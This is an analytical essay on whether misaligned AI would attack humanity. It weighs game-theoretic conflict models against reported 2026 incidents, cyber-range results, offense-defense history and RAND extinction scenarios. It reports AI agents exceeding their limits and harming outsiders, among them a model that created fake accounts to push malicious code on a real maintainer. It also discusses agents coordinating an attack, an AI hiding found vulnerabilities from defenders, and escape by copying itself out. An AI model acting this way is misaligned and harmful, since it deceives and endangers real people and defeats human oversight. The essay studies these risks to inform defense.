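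However, the sacrifice was often small. Recruiters looked for agents that had nearly used up their budget for the task, and told at least one that it had no score left to lose. The group also duplicated work and sometimes fell into open disputes. One researcher pointed out that the agents had been trained to work with others in some settings, so their cooperation may not mean that copies of a model naturally share goals.

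The investigators had six days at OpenAI and more material than they could read. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze it, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and they warn that its summaries may exaggerate how well the agents coordinated. The inquiry did not cover whether the agents would have done something much worse in other circumstances. One of the investigators, writing personally in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. The attack is certainly a warning about how quickly many agents can organize, but it is weaker evidence about whether they would want to disempower humans, since no agent needed to do that to get a better score.

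### Does it matter to an AI that the victim is real?

A second incident that month shows more about how an AI treats harm to outsiders. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, was testing whether several models could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It had given them internet access and turned off some of their safeguards. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unauthorized action against real people or organizations.

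Most of these cases involved Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took such actions in nine of its 43 runs. If the two counts use the same standard, the other models did so in only one of their 79 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI has found no real-world harm. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the behavior "a severe form of dishonesty".

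In August the institute was not yet sure whether the model thought the maintainer was real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes an agent that decided the website was real but thought the developers on it were part of the test.

Researchers at the institute then recreated the situation in simulation to see what would change the model's behavior. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that telling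 the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not lower the rate of attack. Other companies' models gave similar results, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

A player that weighs harm to others against its own gain should attack less often when it learns that the harm is real. Mythos 5 may have given the harm no weight, or it may not have believed the researchers. Its answers to direct questions suggest that it did believe them, but a model can act on a different assumption during a long task than the one it states when asked. Anthropic had already described Mythos 5 in September as unusually reckless and prone to biased reasoning, after studying four earlier incidents.

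This matters for deterrence as well as for ethics. Threats, trade and legal rights can change what an AI does only if it considers them when it acts. An AI that convinces itself that a real person is simulated could also convince itself that a real threat of retaliation is simulated. The models that Dhoot and colleagues trained did respond to payoffs, but the researchers stated those payoffs in explicit numbers and asked for a single choice. The agent in the British test received no information about what it might lose by attacking.

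### From a test to a real conflict

Tests can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is. Mythos 5 may have behaved worse because it mistook real people for part of a simulation. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the institute's replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested, which may be why they behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Good behavior deserves less trust when a model suspects a test. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat harmful behavior as important evidence even when a model says it thinks the situation is simulated. This is sensible because a model that makes this mistake in a test can make it elsewhere.

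The incidents of 2026 are also too different to treat as repeated observations of one tendency. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that OpenAI's agents had found a way out of containment, while UK AISI had connected its agents to the internet on purpose. In his view, the common factor was that nobody was monitoring the agents. If he is right, the incidents are as much evidence about the human player as about the AI. The human player in the matrix knows what game it is in, whereas these humans found out only afterward that their agents had been attacking people.

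None of the agents attacked in Salib and Goldstein's sense, since none tried to permanently stop humans from pursuing their goals. They made limited attacks for limited ends. Salib and Goldstein expect a rational AI to avoid such attacks, but real agents evidently do make them, and this gives humans a warning. UK AISI has since searched about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behavior and is adding live monitoring to its tests, iTnews reports.

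The absence of larger attacks is not reassuring, because agents that could not have won an all-out conflict had no reason to start one under any of these models, whatever they wanted. The same agents might behave differently with much better odds. A patient AI that expected its odds to improve would also have a reason to avoid even the small attacks that exposed these agents.

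## Does the evidence from cyber operations show offense ahead?

Cyber operations are a good place to check Salib and Goldstein's assumption that offense has the advantage, because AI systems already attack and defend computer networks, and researchers can measure how often they succeed and at what cost. Many officials believe this assumption holds in cyberspace, and in 2026 AI models began to break into well-built networks cheaply when nobody was guarding them. It is much less clear whether they could do the same against an alert defender.

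### Cost, skill and time

Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, argues that the common belief that cyber operations favor the offense rests on neither a clear concept nor a measurement. Slayton proposes comparing the value of an attack to the attacker, minus its cost, with the value of defense to the defender, minus its cost. Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio compares only the costs. By Slayton's measure, an attack can be worth making even if it costs far more than the defense against it, as long as the attacker values the target enough.

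Slayton's main case is Stuxnet, the malware that the United States and Israel used to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment. It probably cost the attackers much more than it cost Iran, and it delayed the Iranian program by less than three months. The attackers spent most of the money on intelligence, because they had to know how Iranian engineers controlled the pressure in their centrifuges, and people generally don't store such knowledge on computers. But both sides valued the nuclear program at far more than they spent on the attack or the defense, so Slayton warns that a determined attacker may be willing to spend as much again.

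Skill affects the costs on both sides. A larger and more complex system has more flaws, and an attacker needs only one that the defender has missed. But defenders have full access to their own systems and can scan them continually, while attackers can reach only certain parts. Slayton concludes that attackers have mostly succeeded because their goals were simple, such as copying a file, and their victims managed their systems badly. Making a machine fail in a particular way is a more complex goal.

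Lohn collected nine arguments that offense has the advantage and nine that defense does, and several of them directly conflict. For example, attackers choose when to strike, but an attack takes time, and defenders can watch their own networks while it is under way. Attackers need to succeed only once, but they have to get through every layer of defense to do so.

Both arguments in the last pair can be true, depending on the network. Suppose a network has 20 separate entrances and an attacker has a 10 percent chance at each. The attacker gets in 88 percent of the time. If the attacker instead has to get through four layers, with a 50 percent chance at each, the attack succeeds only 6 percent of the time. Lohn examined each argument and found that AI would strengthen some, weaken others and leave the rest unchanged, so there is no single answer to whether AI helps offense or defense.

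Lohn also considered 48 propositions about cyber conflict that Jervis had compiled with Jason Healey and Divyam Nandrajog. Two of them are that cyber capabilities are likely to be first-strike weapons and that they don't last. These are connected, because someone who knows of a secret flaw in an enemy's software has a reason to use it soon, before the enemy repairs it. Jervis saw the same danger in nuclear missiles that an enemy could destroy on the ground. An AI or a government that relied on secret flaws would feel this pressure even if attacking were expensive.

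### A race to find the same flaws

AI makes it easier for both attackers and defenders to search software for flaws. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) models which side benefits when both search for zero days, which are flaws that the attacker knows about and the defender does not. Suppose a system has *N* flaws, of which the attacker finds *a* and the defender finds *d*, each at random. The attacker can then expect to have *a* × (*N* − *d*)/*N* zero days.

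With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the number rises and then falls. The last column is an addition to their model and assumes that each side finds exactly the number of flaws shown.

| Flaws that each side finds | Average number of zero days | Chance that the attacker has at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 90 percent |
| 3 | 2.1 | 99 percent |
| 5 | 2.5 | Over 99 percent |
| 8 | 1.6 | 98 percent |
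| 9 | 0.9 | 90 percent |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

When both sides search only a little, they rarely find the same flaws, so more searching gives the attacker more zero days. With enough searching, the defender finds most of the flaws, leaving the attacker little to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany went around it. With twice the resources on both sides, the defenders might have done better.

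The pattern does not hold everywhere. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect more missiles on both sides to keep favoring the attacker, at least when a ship defends itself with interceptor missiles. Some interceptors always miss, and a ship can launch only so many before they get in each other's way. More searching for vulnerabilities eventually helps the defender only if the defender can cover nearly every point where an attack might come.

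The last column of the table is less encouraging for defenders than the middle one. If a single zero day is enough to break in, extra effort by both sides hardly helps the defender until the defender has found every flaw. In a system with 1,000 flaws, an attacker who finds 99 percent of them can still expect to have about ten zero days if the defender also finds 99 percent. The average matters more if an attack needs several flaws at once, as with Stuxnet, which used four.

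Three features of the model also affect how well it applies to AI:

- **Independent searches.** The model assumes that finding a flaw makes one side no more likely to find what the other has found. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that automated tools may find more of the same flaws than people do, which would help the defender. In the extreme case, if both sides used a tool that always found flaws in the same order, equal effort would leave the attacker with none.
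- **No new flaws.** Programmers keep adding code, and some of it has flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe think that automation would decisively favor defense if defenders could find most flaws faster than programmers introduced them.
- **Instant repair.** A flaw stops being useful to the attacker as soon as the defender finds it. In practice, a software maker has to write a repair and every user has to install it, and until then an attacker can still use the flaw.

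Garfinkel and Dafoe also deliberately leave the first-strike advantage out of their model. In Powell's model, that advantage helps decide whether a settlement can hold. Garfinkel and Dafoe's result therefore bears more on an attacker's chance of winning than on whether peace can last.

### What AI models can now break into

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking ability with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to take over. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the model succeeded in three of ten attempts and a later version succeeded in six.

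By December two OpenAI models had solved a much harder range called Zero Energy in every run that finished, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes. Earlier ranges contained a weak path that the designers had put there for a model to find. Zero Energy had none. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with a security firm, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The results were:

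| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (older) | None | | |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. AISI's chief executive wrote that the institute had expected the range to hold for much longer.

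The test conditions favored the attacker. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the results do not apply to the public versions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

The lack of a security team matters most for the balance between offense and defense. Two of Lohn's arguments for defense are that attacks take time and that defenders can observe their own networks, and neither applies if nobody is monitoring the network. Fifteen hours may give an alert team plenty of time to notice an intruder and disconnect the machines it has taken over. The range therefore comes closest to measuring a surprise attack on a well-defended but unmonitored network.

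Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence of ability, but they do not prove that the model always wins. A model with an 80 percent chance of success would do the same about 7 percent of the time. In the varied matrix, attack became dominant when the chance of success rose above 80 percent, so even in this favorable setting, the test does not quite establish that the model is above the threshold. The matrix also concerns a far more difficult attack.

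Other tests show more failures. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports on challenges that use real software and hardware:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14 percent | 63 percent |
| Medium | 15 percent | 30 percent |
| Hard | 17 percent | 39 percent |
| Elite | 0 | 0 |

GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every finished run on Zero Energy but failed more than a third of the easy challenges here, so its success against one simulated network is a poor guide to how it would do against a different target. But it did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol in both tests, so a measured failure rate may soon be out of date.

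The price of finding a single flaw has fallen even faster. Xint, a company that sells automated security testing, asked several publicly available models to find one critical flaw in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* reports that models could not find the flaw in May, but could find it for $43 in July and $4 in September. The cheapest successful search took 13 minutes, while an earlier model ran for 25 hours and cost $350 without finding anything.

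This example involves only one flaw, which Xint already knew was there. Xint also has a commercial reason to stress how cheap hacking has become. More importantly, the price fell for defenders as well as attackers. Google can look for flaws in its browser with the same models a criminal uses, and in Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms both sides have moved down the same table.

### Attacks and repairs in the real world

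At first, defenders were quicker than attackers to use the new tools on a large scale. In September, Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported that software makers had been releasing fixes at record rates since June, with no comparable rise in attacks. In early November, the head of the NCSC said that large companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that experts had still not seen a matching rise in exploitation.

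Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. The two statements can both be true if attackers were using AI more often but exploiting few of the newly discovered flaws. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the agency found that the attackers had exploited no new flaws, which fits this explanation. They combined programs that security professionals had designed for authorized tests with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones.

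These programs search more thoroughly than people, learn from failures at once and cost little to run. In minutes, they can find a forgotten password or an unprotected connection that might once have gone unnoticed for years. They are also noisy and therefore easy to detect, though the NCSC warns that future versions may be stealthier. The agency mainly concluded that ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

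The NCSC's finding supports Slayton's view that attackers succeed mostly because defenders manage their systems badly. It does not show that defense has the advantage, because an attack still succeeds even if the victim could have prevented it. The answer depends on whether one compares attackers with the defenses that organizations could have or the ones they do have, and an AI deciding whether to attack would face the ones they do have. The finding also means that defenders could make many improvements without new inventions.

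The record number of repairs is also hard to interpret. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, defenders benefit from more searching only once they have found a large share of the flaws, and nobody knows how many flaws there are. A thousand repairs in a month would be very reassuring if the Linux kernel had 1,500 flaws, but much less so if it had 100,000. A better sign for defense would be if fewer new flaws were found while the search tools kept improving.

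After finding flaws, defenders also have to fix them. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that after the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised organizations to expose fewer systems to the internet and to install patches within hours. But a patch can break something else, and a hospital may not be able to restart its computers as soon as a patch is released. Attackers don't face these problems, and Lohn counts defenders' need for reliability and their heavier bureaucracy among the advantages of offense.

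For a similar reason, Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders at first. Martin reports that Chismon thinks systems that defend a network by themselves are not yet mature enough to rely on. An attacker whose AI makes a mistake can usually try again, but a defending AI that makes one may shut down the business it was meant to protect. This explains a temporary advantage for offense, which would shrink if automated defense became more dependable.

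### From measurements to payoffs

Using such figures in a conflict model requires deciding which part of a payoff each one measures. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues, 2026) offers a simple model in which players attack and defend with the help of AI. An attack costs the attacker c and brings a benefit b if it succeeds. A defended target stops the attack with probability p. The average gain from attacking a defended target is b(1 − p) − c, so the attacker loses on average when p is greater than 1 − c/b.

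Cheaper attacks can make crime profitable even if the attacks get no better. Suppose breaking into a company is worth $10,000 to a criminal. If an attempt costs $429, the median for GPT-6 Astra, the defense must stop all but about one attempt in 23 to make attacking unprofitable. At GPT-6.2 Astra's $168, it must stop all but about one in 60.

The test results cover only some of what the payoff needs:

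| Part of the payoff | Closest measurement from 2026 | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an attack | $168 for a median run on Zero Energy | Any punishment or retaliation |
| Chance that defense works | GPT-6.2 Astra failed in none of 12 runs | Defenders who respond |
| Cost of defense | $4 to find one browser flaw | Writing, testing and installing the repair |
| Attacker's gain and victim's loss | None | Everything |

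Leaving out losses from retaliation makes a great difference. An attacker who fails in Bashir and colleagues' game loses only what it spent on the attempt, while a side that fails in Salib and Goldstein's conflict loses everything. Under Salib and Goldstein's payoffs, a defense such as the off-switch needs to work only slightly more than 40 percent of the time to make attacking a peaceful opponent not worthwhile, compared with 98 percent of the time to deter the criminal. A defense that is almost useless against ordinary hacking could therefore still deter an all-out attack.

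Cybercrime also differs from an open AI attack on humanity because criminals can try repeatedly. A criminal with a 2 percent chance of success per attempt, at $168 each, can make 50 attempts for $8,400 and have a 64 percent chance of getting in at least once. An AI that attacked openly would probably get one chance, but it could try again if its failures went unnoticed or nobody knew who was responsible. Detecting failed attacks and tracing them to their source may therefore do more to deter an AI than stopping a slightly larger share of attacks.

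Bashir and colleagues' main result is that defense wins under a much wider range of conditions when each player interacts only with four neighbors on a grid than when everyone can interact with everyone else. Players in the model tend to copy others who are doing better. On the grid, defenders form clusters that attackers gain nothing by invading, whereas attackers and defenders persist side by side when everyone can interact. Bashir and colleagues conclude that organizing defenders into local networks could make them more secure without any additional reward for defending.

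Part of this result comes from how the game rewards defense. A player who invests in defense receives a benefit for not being breached even when its neighbor is peaceful, while an undefended player with a peaceful neighbor gets nothing, although it wasn't breached either. Defending is therefore the better choice even in a world without attackers. In one of the examples meant to favor defense, an attack also uses up as much as the most it could win, so attacking would bring no net gain even against an undefended target.

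The grid also represents the internet poorly, since an attacker online can reach a distant target as easily as a near one. And no player is ever permanently defeated. A player who is attacked can attack and defend again in the next round, so the game describes constant raiding better than a war for control of everything.

### From one network to all of humanity

To disempower humans permanently, an AI would have to do far more than take over a company's computers. It might need to control or disable power stations, communications and armies, and then keep humans from recovering. If this required breaking into 20 independent networks, an AI with a 95 percent chance at each would have only a 36 percent chance of breaking into them all. In the varied matrix, an attack on a peaceful opponent needs a 60 percent chance of success to break even.

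But real networks are not independent, because many run the same software. Lohn lists the internet's common points of failure among the features of cyber conflict. An AI that found a flaw in a widely used operating system might get into all 20 networks or none, so its chance of getting into all of them would stay close to 95 percent. Variety in software would then protect humans better than making each network slightly stronger, because an attacker would have to succeed many times.

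Attacks on physical equipment are also harder than attacks on information, as Stuxnet showed. AI can reduce part of that difference, because Slayton found that skilled labor dominated the costs for both sides, and a model that works for a few dollars an hour can replace some of that labor. According to Yellow, the later version of Claude Mythos Preview also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had solved it. But engineers have never written down some of the knowledge these attacks require, and an AI would have to learn it from people or from working in the plant.

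Evidence from wars between states supports the same conclusion. Lohn notes that many scholars consider the effects of cyberattacks small and reversible, and that Russia relied mostly on conventional weapons in its invasion of Ukraine. This evidence may understate what hacking can do, because hacking also yields intelligence over long periods. It also comes from attacks by human hackers, whose time was expensive. Still, Russia has one of the world's most capable hacking forces and did not find that it could win a war through hacking.

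Cyber ability may matter more for helping an AI escape than for helping it defeat humanity. Copying files to an outside computer is a simple goal, which favors offense, and it doesn't require knowledge of industrial equipment such as centrifuges. A hidden copy would leave the AI with less to lose from a failed attack, so it would be willing to attack with a lower chance of winning. The models' success on Zero Energy is therefore a reason to worry about conflict even if an AI would be unlikely to defeat humanity.

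None of these tests measured the first-strike advantage, because only one side attacked in each. A suitable test would give two teams a network each, let both attack and defend, and vary which team moved first. It would also need to measure whether the team that moved second could restore its systems from backups, because a side that can recover from an attack has less reason to strike first.

### Whose side is the defenders' AI on?

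Most of the evidence from 2026 is about people using AI to attack other people. In such a conflict, both sides can use similar models, so better models help defenders as well as attackers. In a conflict between humans and misaligned AI, the AI might have the best tool for finding flaws.

An extension of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, which is not in their paper, can show how much this matters. Suppose humans ask an AI to search a system with ten flaws, and it finds nine. If it reports all nine and humans repair them, the AI knows of no flaw it could use in an attack. If it reports only seven, it keeps two zero days, and humans may think the system is safer than before. The overlap between searches no longer helps the defender, because the AI decides which of its discoveries humans learn about.

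Humans could check the AI's work with a different AI. If the second AI independently found half of the flaws, it would catch at least one of the two hidden ones about three-quarters of the time. Finding even one could expose the first AI's dishonesty, which might deter it from hiding any. But the check fails if the two systems cooperate, as two different OpenAI models did in the attack on Hugging Face. It is also hard to tell whether an AI concealed a flaw or honestly missed it.

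Another option is to rely on an older and weaker model that humans have more reason to trust, but this could weaken security considerably. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on the network that its successors always took over. As a rough illustration, suppose that each model's success rate on Irregular's easy challenges is the share of 100 flaws it would find, and that the attacker and defender search independently. The attacker would have about 23 zero days if both sides used GPT-6 Astra, and about 54 if the defender had only GPT-5.6 Sol.

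Defenders who want to keep up may therefore have to give their most capable AI systems a large role before they know whether those systems are trustworthy. To protect a network, an AI needs to see how the network is built and may need permission to change it. Lohn observes that insiders can do a lot of damage with little technical skill because they already have access. A misaligned AI in charge of humans' defenses would not need to break in, so its attack could be much more likely to succeed than any test against an outside network would indicate.

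## How costly would an all-out attack be for either side?

An all-out attack would reach far beyond computer networks and could destroy much of what the attacker hoped to win. In Salib and Goldstein's matrix, humans and the AI lose the same amount from each kind of attack. Evidence from past wars and two RAND studies suggests that their losses would differ and would depend on how far the AI had spread and whether it could run without human workers.

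### Does strong offense lead to war?

Biddle (2001) points out in *Rebuilding the foundations of offense-defense theory* that political scientists have used the offense-defense balance to explain matters as different as alliances and the First World War. Stephen Van Evera, one of the theory's main defenders, gives ten reasons why easy conquest leads to war and tests them on cases that include Europe since 1789 and ancient China.

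Fearon found that great powers in Europe fought less often when offense was stronger, the opposite of what we would expect if the theory were right. The balance is hard to measure because several inventions usually arrive together, and nobody knows how to weigh railways that speed up an invasion against rifles that help to stop one. Fearon therefore inferred it from the wars themselves, treating long wars of attrition with few decisive battles as evidence of strong defense and short, decisive wars as evidence of strong offense.

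| | 1648–1789 | 1815–1913 |
|---|---|---|
| Wars between great powers | 20 (0.14 a year) | 4 (0.04 a year) |
| Average length of wars involving a great power | 5.3 years | 1.0 year |
| Average great-power battle deaths in those wars | 152,000 | 39,000 |
| Battle deaths per country per year of fighting | 6,000 | 34,000 |

In the earlier period, armies spent much of their time besieging fortified towns, and a successful campaign might capture one small city. Napoleon's mass armies, and later armies moved by rail, could reach the enemy's capital in weeks. By Fearon's measure, offense had become much stronger, yet great powers fought one another less than a third as often.

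Fearon's explanation is that strong offense makes war riskier for the people who decide on it. Before the French Revolution, no great-power monarch in this period was dethroned because of a lost war. Between 1815 and 1975, about 19 percent of governments that fought a war were removed by violence, as were 30 percent of those that lost one and 44 percent of those that lost a war they had started. Governments also seem to have become more careful about which wars they started. Great powers won slightly more than half of the wars they started before 1800 and almost three-quarters of those they started in the nineteenth century.

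The same paper illustrates this with a ruler whose satisfaction rises with the square root of the territory held, so that losing it all hurts more than doubling it pleases. A war with even chances of total victory and total defeat is then worth only as much to the ruler as holding a quarter of the territory for certain. Adding stalemate as a third, equally likely outcome makes war safer and so more attractive, raising its value to about a third of the territory.

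The same attitude changes the varied matrix, in which a one-sided attack destroyed 1,000 of the 6,000 that the two sides had in peace. The following calculation is an illustration and does not come from Fearon. If both sides value resources as this ruler does, an even chance of winning the 2,000 left after a mutual attack is worth 500 to each, not 1,000. Attack is the dominant strategy when an attack on a peaceful opponent succeeds more than 77 percent of the time, close to the earlier threshold of 80 percent. Just below the threshold, however, the game is now a stag hunt instead of chicken. Fear of losing everything makes both sides less willing to attack a peaceful opponent, but it also makes them more willing to fight back, because giving in to an attack has become a worse gamble too.

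That fear may do less to restrain an AI that already expects deletion, since it has no throne to lose.

Fearon's numbers are limited because the later period includes only four wars between great powers, and the comparison leaves out both the Napoleonic wars and the First World War. The diplomatic settlement of 1815 may have kept the peace for reasons unrelated to weapons. Fearon also concedes that inventions that help attackers and defenders equally can produce short, decisive wars. Although wars between great powers became rarer, their death tolls did not stay low. The five that Fearon counts in the twentieth century killed an average of 4.3 million soldiers.

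Some of the evidence in the same paper favors the theory. Of 67 wars between states since 1815, 59 were between neighbors or countries separated by less than 150 miles of water, and distance makes an attack more expensive. But neighbors also have more to quarrel about, which may explain part of the pattern. Humans and AIs would not be separated by distance, since the AI would run on machines in human cities. Great powers have also avoided fighting each other since nuclear weapons made conquest of a nuclear state almost unthinkable.

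Other researchers have reached conflicting results. Adams (2003), in *Attack and Conquer?*, used the technology of the time to judge whether offense, defense or deterrence had the advantage among great powers and nuclear states from 1800 to 1997. Which of the three had the advantage significantly predicted both attack and conquest. *Offense-defense theory*, a statistical study of the international system, cast doubt on the claim that shifts in the balance have an important effect on wars or smaller military disputes.

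Fearon and Adams may disagree partly because they cover different periods. Adams's data begin after the age of sieges, which supplies most of Fearon's evidence against the theory, and include the nuclear age, which Fearon also thinks supports it. The historical record therefore gives only weak support to the idea that strong offense by itself makes war likely. This is a reason to doubt that strong offense is enough to produce the order of payoffs that Salib and Goldstein assume, but it does not contradict their arithmetic, because a player with payoffs in that order would attack.

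### New weapons and the skill to use them

People often mistake an increase in one side's power for a shift in favor of offense. Fearon's example is the tank. Germany used tanks better than its neighbors in 1940 and overran France, which gave the tank a reputation as an offensive weapon, but Germany's advantage was a temporary lead in power. By the 1970s both sides in Europe knew how to use tanks, and many analysts thought the defense would hold.

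In the bargaining model, a new weapon that humans could not match would let an AI demand a larger share of resources, but it would not make a peace deal harder to reach. A deal would be harder to reach if the weapon instead favored whichever side struck first.

According to *Military Power* (2005), a review of a book by Biddle, the book's central argument is that how an army uses its forces does as much to decide land wars as their size or technology. If so, nobody can predict the outcome of a war between humans and AI from a list of weapons. An AI might also quickly learn to use its forces well, since it could rehearse in simulation far more often than human officers.

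In Ukraine, a small drone that costs a few hundred dollars can destroy an armored vehicle worth millions, so individual attacks have become much cheaper. Both armies have responded with radio jamming, nets over roads and drones that hunt other drones. Both also use drones that trail a fiber-optic cable, which jamming can't affect. Because drones can detect almost anything that moves in the open, they have made it harder to gather troops for an advance. After the first year of the full-scale invasion, the front moved slowly for long periods, with heavy losses. By Fearon's measure, defense is strong in this war.

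Cheap drones can give a large first-strike advantage against unprepared targets, even though they make it harder to conquer a prepared enemy. In June 2025, Ukraine smuggled more than 100 small drones into Russia in trucks and used them to hit bombers at several air bases. The aircraft were worth vastly more than the drones, and most stood in the open. An attack like this works best the first time, since the victim can then build shelters and search trucks. The models would need separate numbers for the first-strike advantage and the difficulty of conquering a prepared enemy.

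### When moderate offense is worst

The models treat a stronger offense as worse for everyone. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (2024) reaches a different conclusion from a model in which two states choose how much to arm and whether to attack:

- With a strong defense, states do best, because a few weapons are enough to deter an attack.
- With a very strong offense, war is likely, but it tends to be short, small and cheap.
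- In between, states do worst. They have to arm heavily to deter each other, and the wars that do break out are long and destructive.

The paper gives historical examples that range from the Warring States periods of China and Japan to the two world wars.

If this is right, two of Salib and Goldstein's assumptions are hard to reconcile. They assume that offense is strong enough to leave a peaceful victim with nothing, and that a mutual attack destroys two-thirds of everything. A war in which offense was that strong might end before it did so much damage. Each side's payoff of 1,000 for mutual attack would then be too low. The war would do less harm but be easier to start, since in the varied matrix a less destructive mutual war lowered the odds at which attack became dominant from 80 percent to 60 percent.

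A short war is less reassuring if the loser can never recover. When a state loses quickly, most of its people survive and may later regain their independence. In Salib and Goldstein's model, the attacker disempowers the loser permanently, so even a quick defeat that destroyed little would leave humans permanently disempowered.

### Why biological defense starts late

A disease can spread while people are still identifying it. In 2020, Britain and the United States first authorized a coronavirus vaccine about eleven months after the virus's genetic sequence was published, and most of the world waited longer for a dose. Factories also need time to make masks and other protective equipment once everyone wants them. An attacker can finish preparing before anyone else knows an attack is coming.

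If an outbreak begins with 1,000 infections and doubles every ten days, it reaches about a million infections after 100 days and a billion after 200. A vaccine that took 100 days would arrive in time to protect most people, while one that took eleven months would arrive after the disease had reached nearly everyone. If masks and distancing stretched the doubling time to 20 days, the outbreak would take 200 days to reach a million infections, giving vaccine makers twice as long.

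The balance therefore depends heavily on what defenders do beforehand. Stocks of good masks and cleaner indoor air protect against many diseases, including ones nobody has identified. Routine monitoring can let the response to an outbreak begin sooner, and factories ready to switch products can shorten the wait for a vaccine. These measures, like better locks on power stations, don't threaten a peaceful AI.

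If an AI used disease as a weapon, humans could not threaten to retaliate the same way, because an AI cannot get sick. But the disease could infect the people who keep the AI's power stations and data centers running, so using it would be dangerous for an AI that still needs them.

### Could an AI kill everyone?

In 2025 a team at RAND studied whether an AI could cause human extinction, leaving aside whether it would want to. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too numerous, adaptable and widely scattered. Michael Vermeer, who led the team, summarizes the results in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, published in Scientific American.

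| Scenario | Finding | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Catastrophic, but probably not extinction | Even the world's 12,000 or so warheads could not reach everyone or ruin all farmland |
| Engineered pandemic | A plausible extinction threat | Isolated communities would survive unless the AI also reached them |
| Deliberate warming of the planet | A real extinction threat if someone made enough very powerful greenhouse gases | The AI would have to run a huge chemical industry without being noticed |

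Human extinction would be very hard to achieve. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and the RAND team thought a few thousand could eventually rebuild the species. However, The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports the team's view that a population already reduced by one catastrophe would be much more vulnerable to the next. The team would not rule out extinction from a pandemic, but could not determine how likely it was.

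The researchers concluded that an AI could cause human extinction only if it had that goal, controlled the physical systems involved, could persuade or deceive people, and could keep operating without human maintainers. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding what they do, avoiding oversight, reaching real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Axios adds that AI agents have recently acted autonomously and maliciously.

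The Existential Risk Observatory (2025), in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, replies that the RAND team used the wrong threshold, because conquerors rarely kill everyone they want to rule. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01 percent of the country's roughly nine million inhabitants. An AI that had taken control could cause extinction later if it wanted to. It might also achieve its aims through propaganda or by hiring people with stolen money.

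One reader fairly objected that RAND had deliberately limited its question to extinction. But the reply to that objection identifies the more relevant question for the conflict models, because an attack in Salib and Goldstein's game can succeed even if all the losers survive. RAND's findings suggest that extinction would be difficult to cause, but they don't show that this kind of attack would be difficult.

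However, Rotterdam is a weak guide to how few deaths would force a surrender. Germany bombed the city after four days of invasion and threatened to bomb others. Most Dutch people also had reason to expect to survive an occupation. People who believed that an AI meant to kill them all would have nothing to gain by surrendering.

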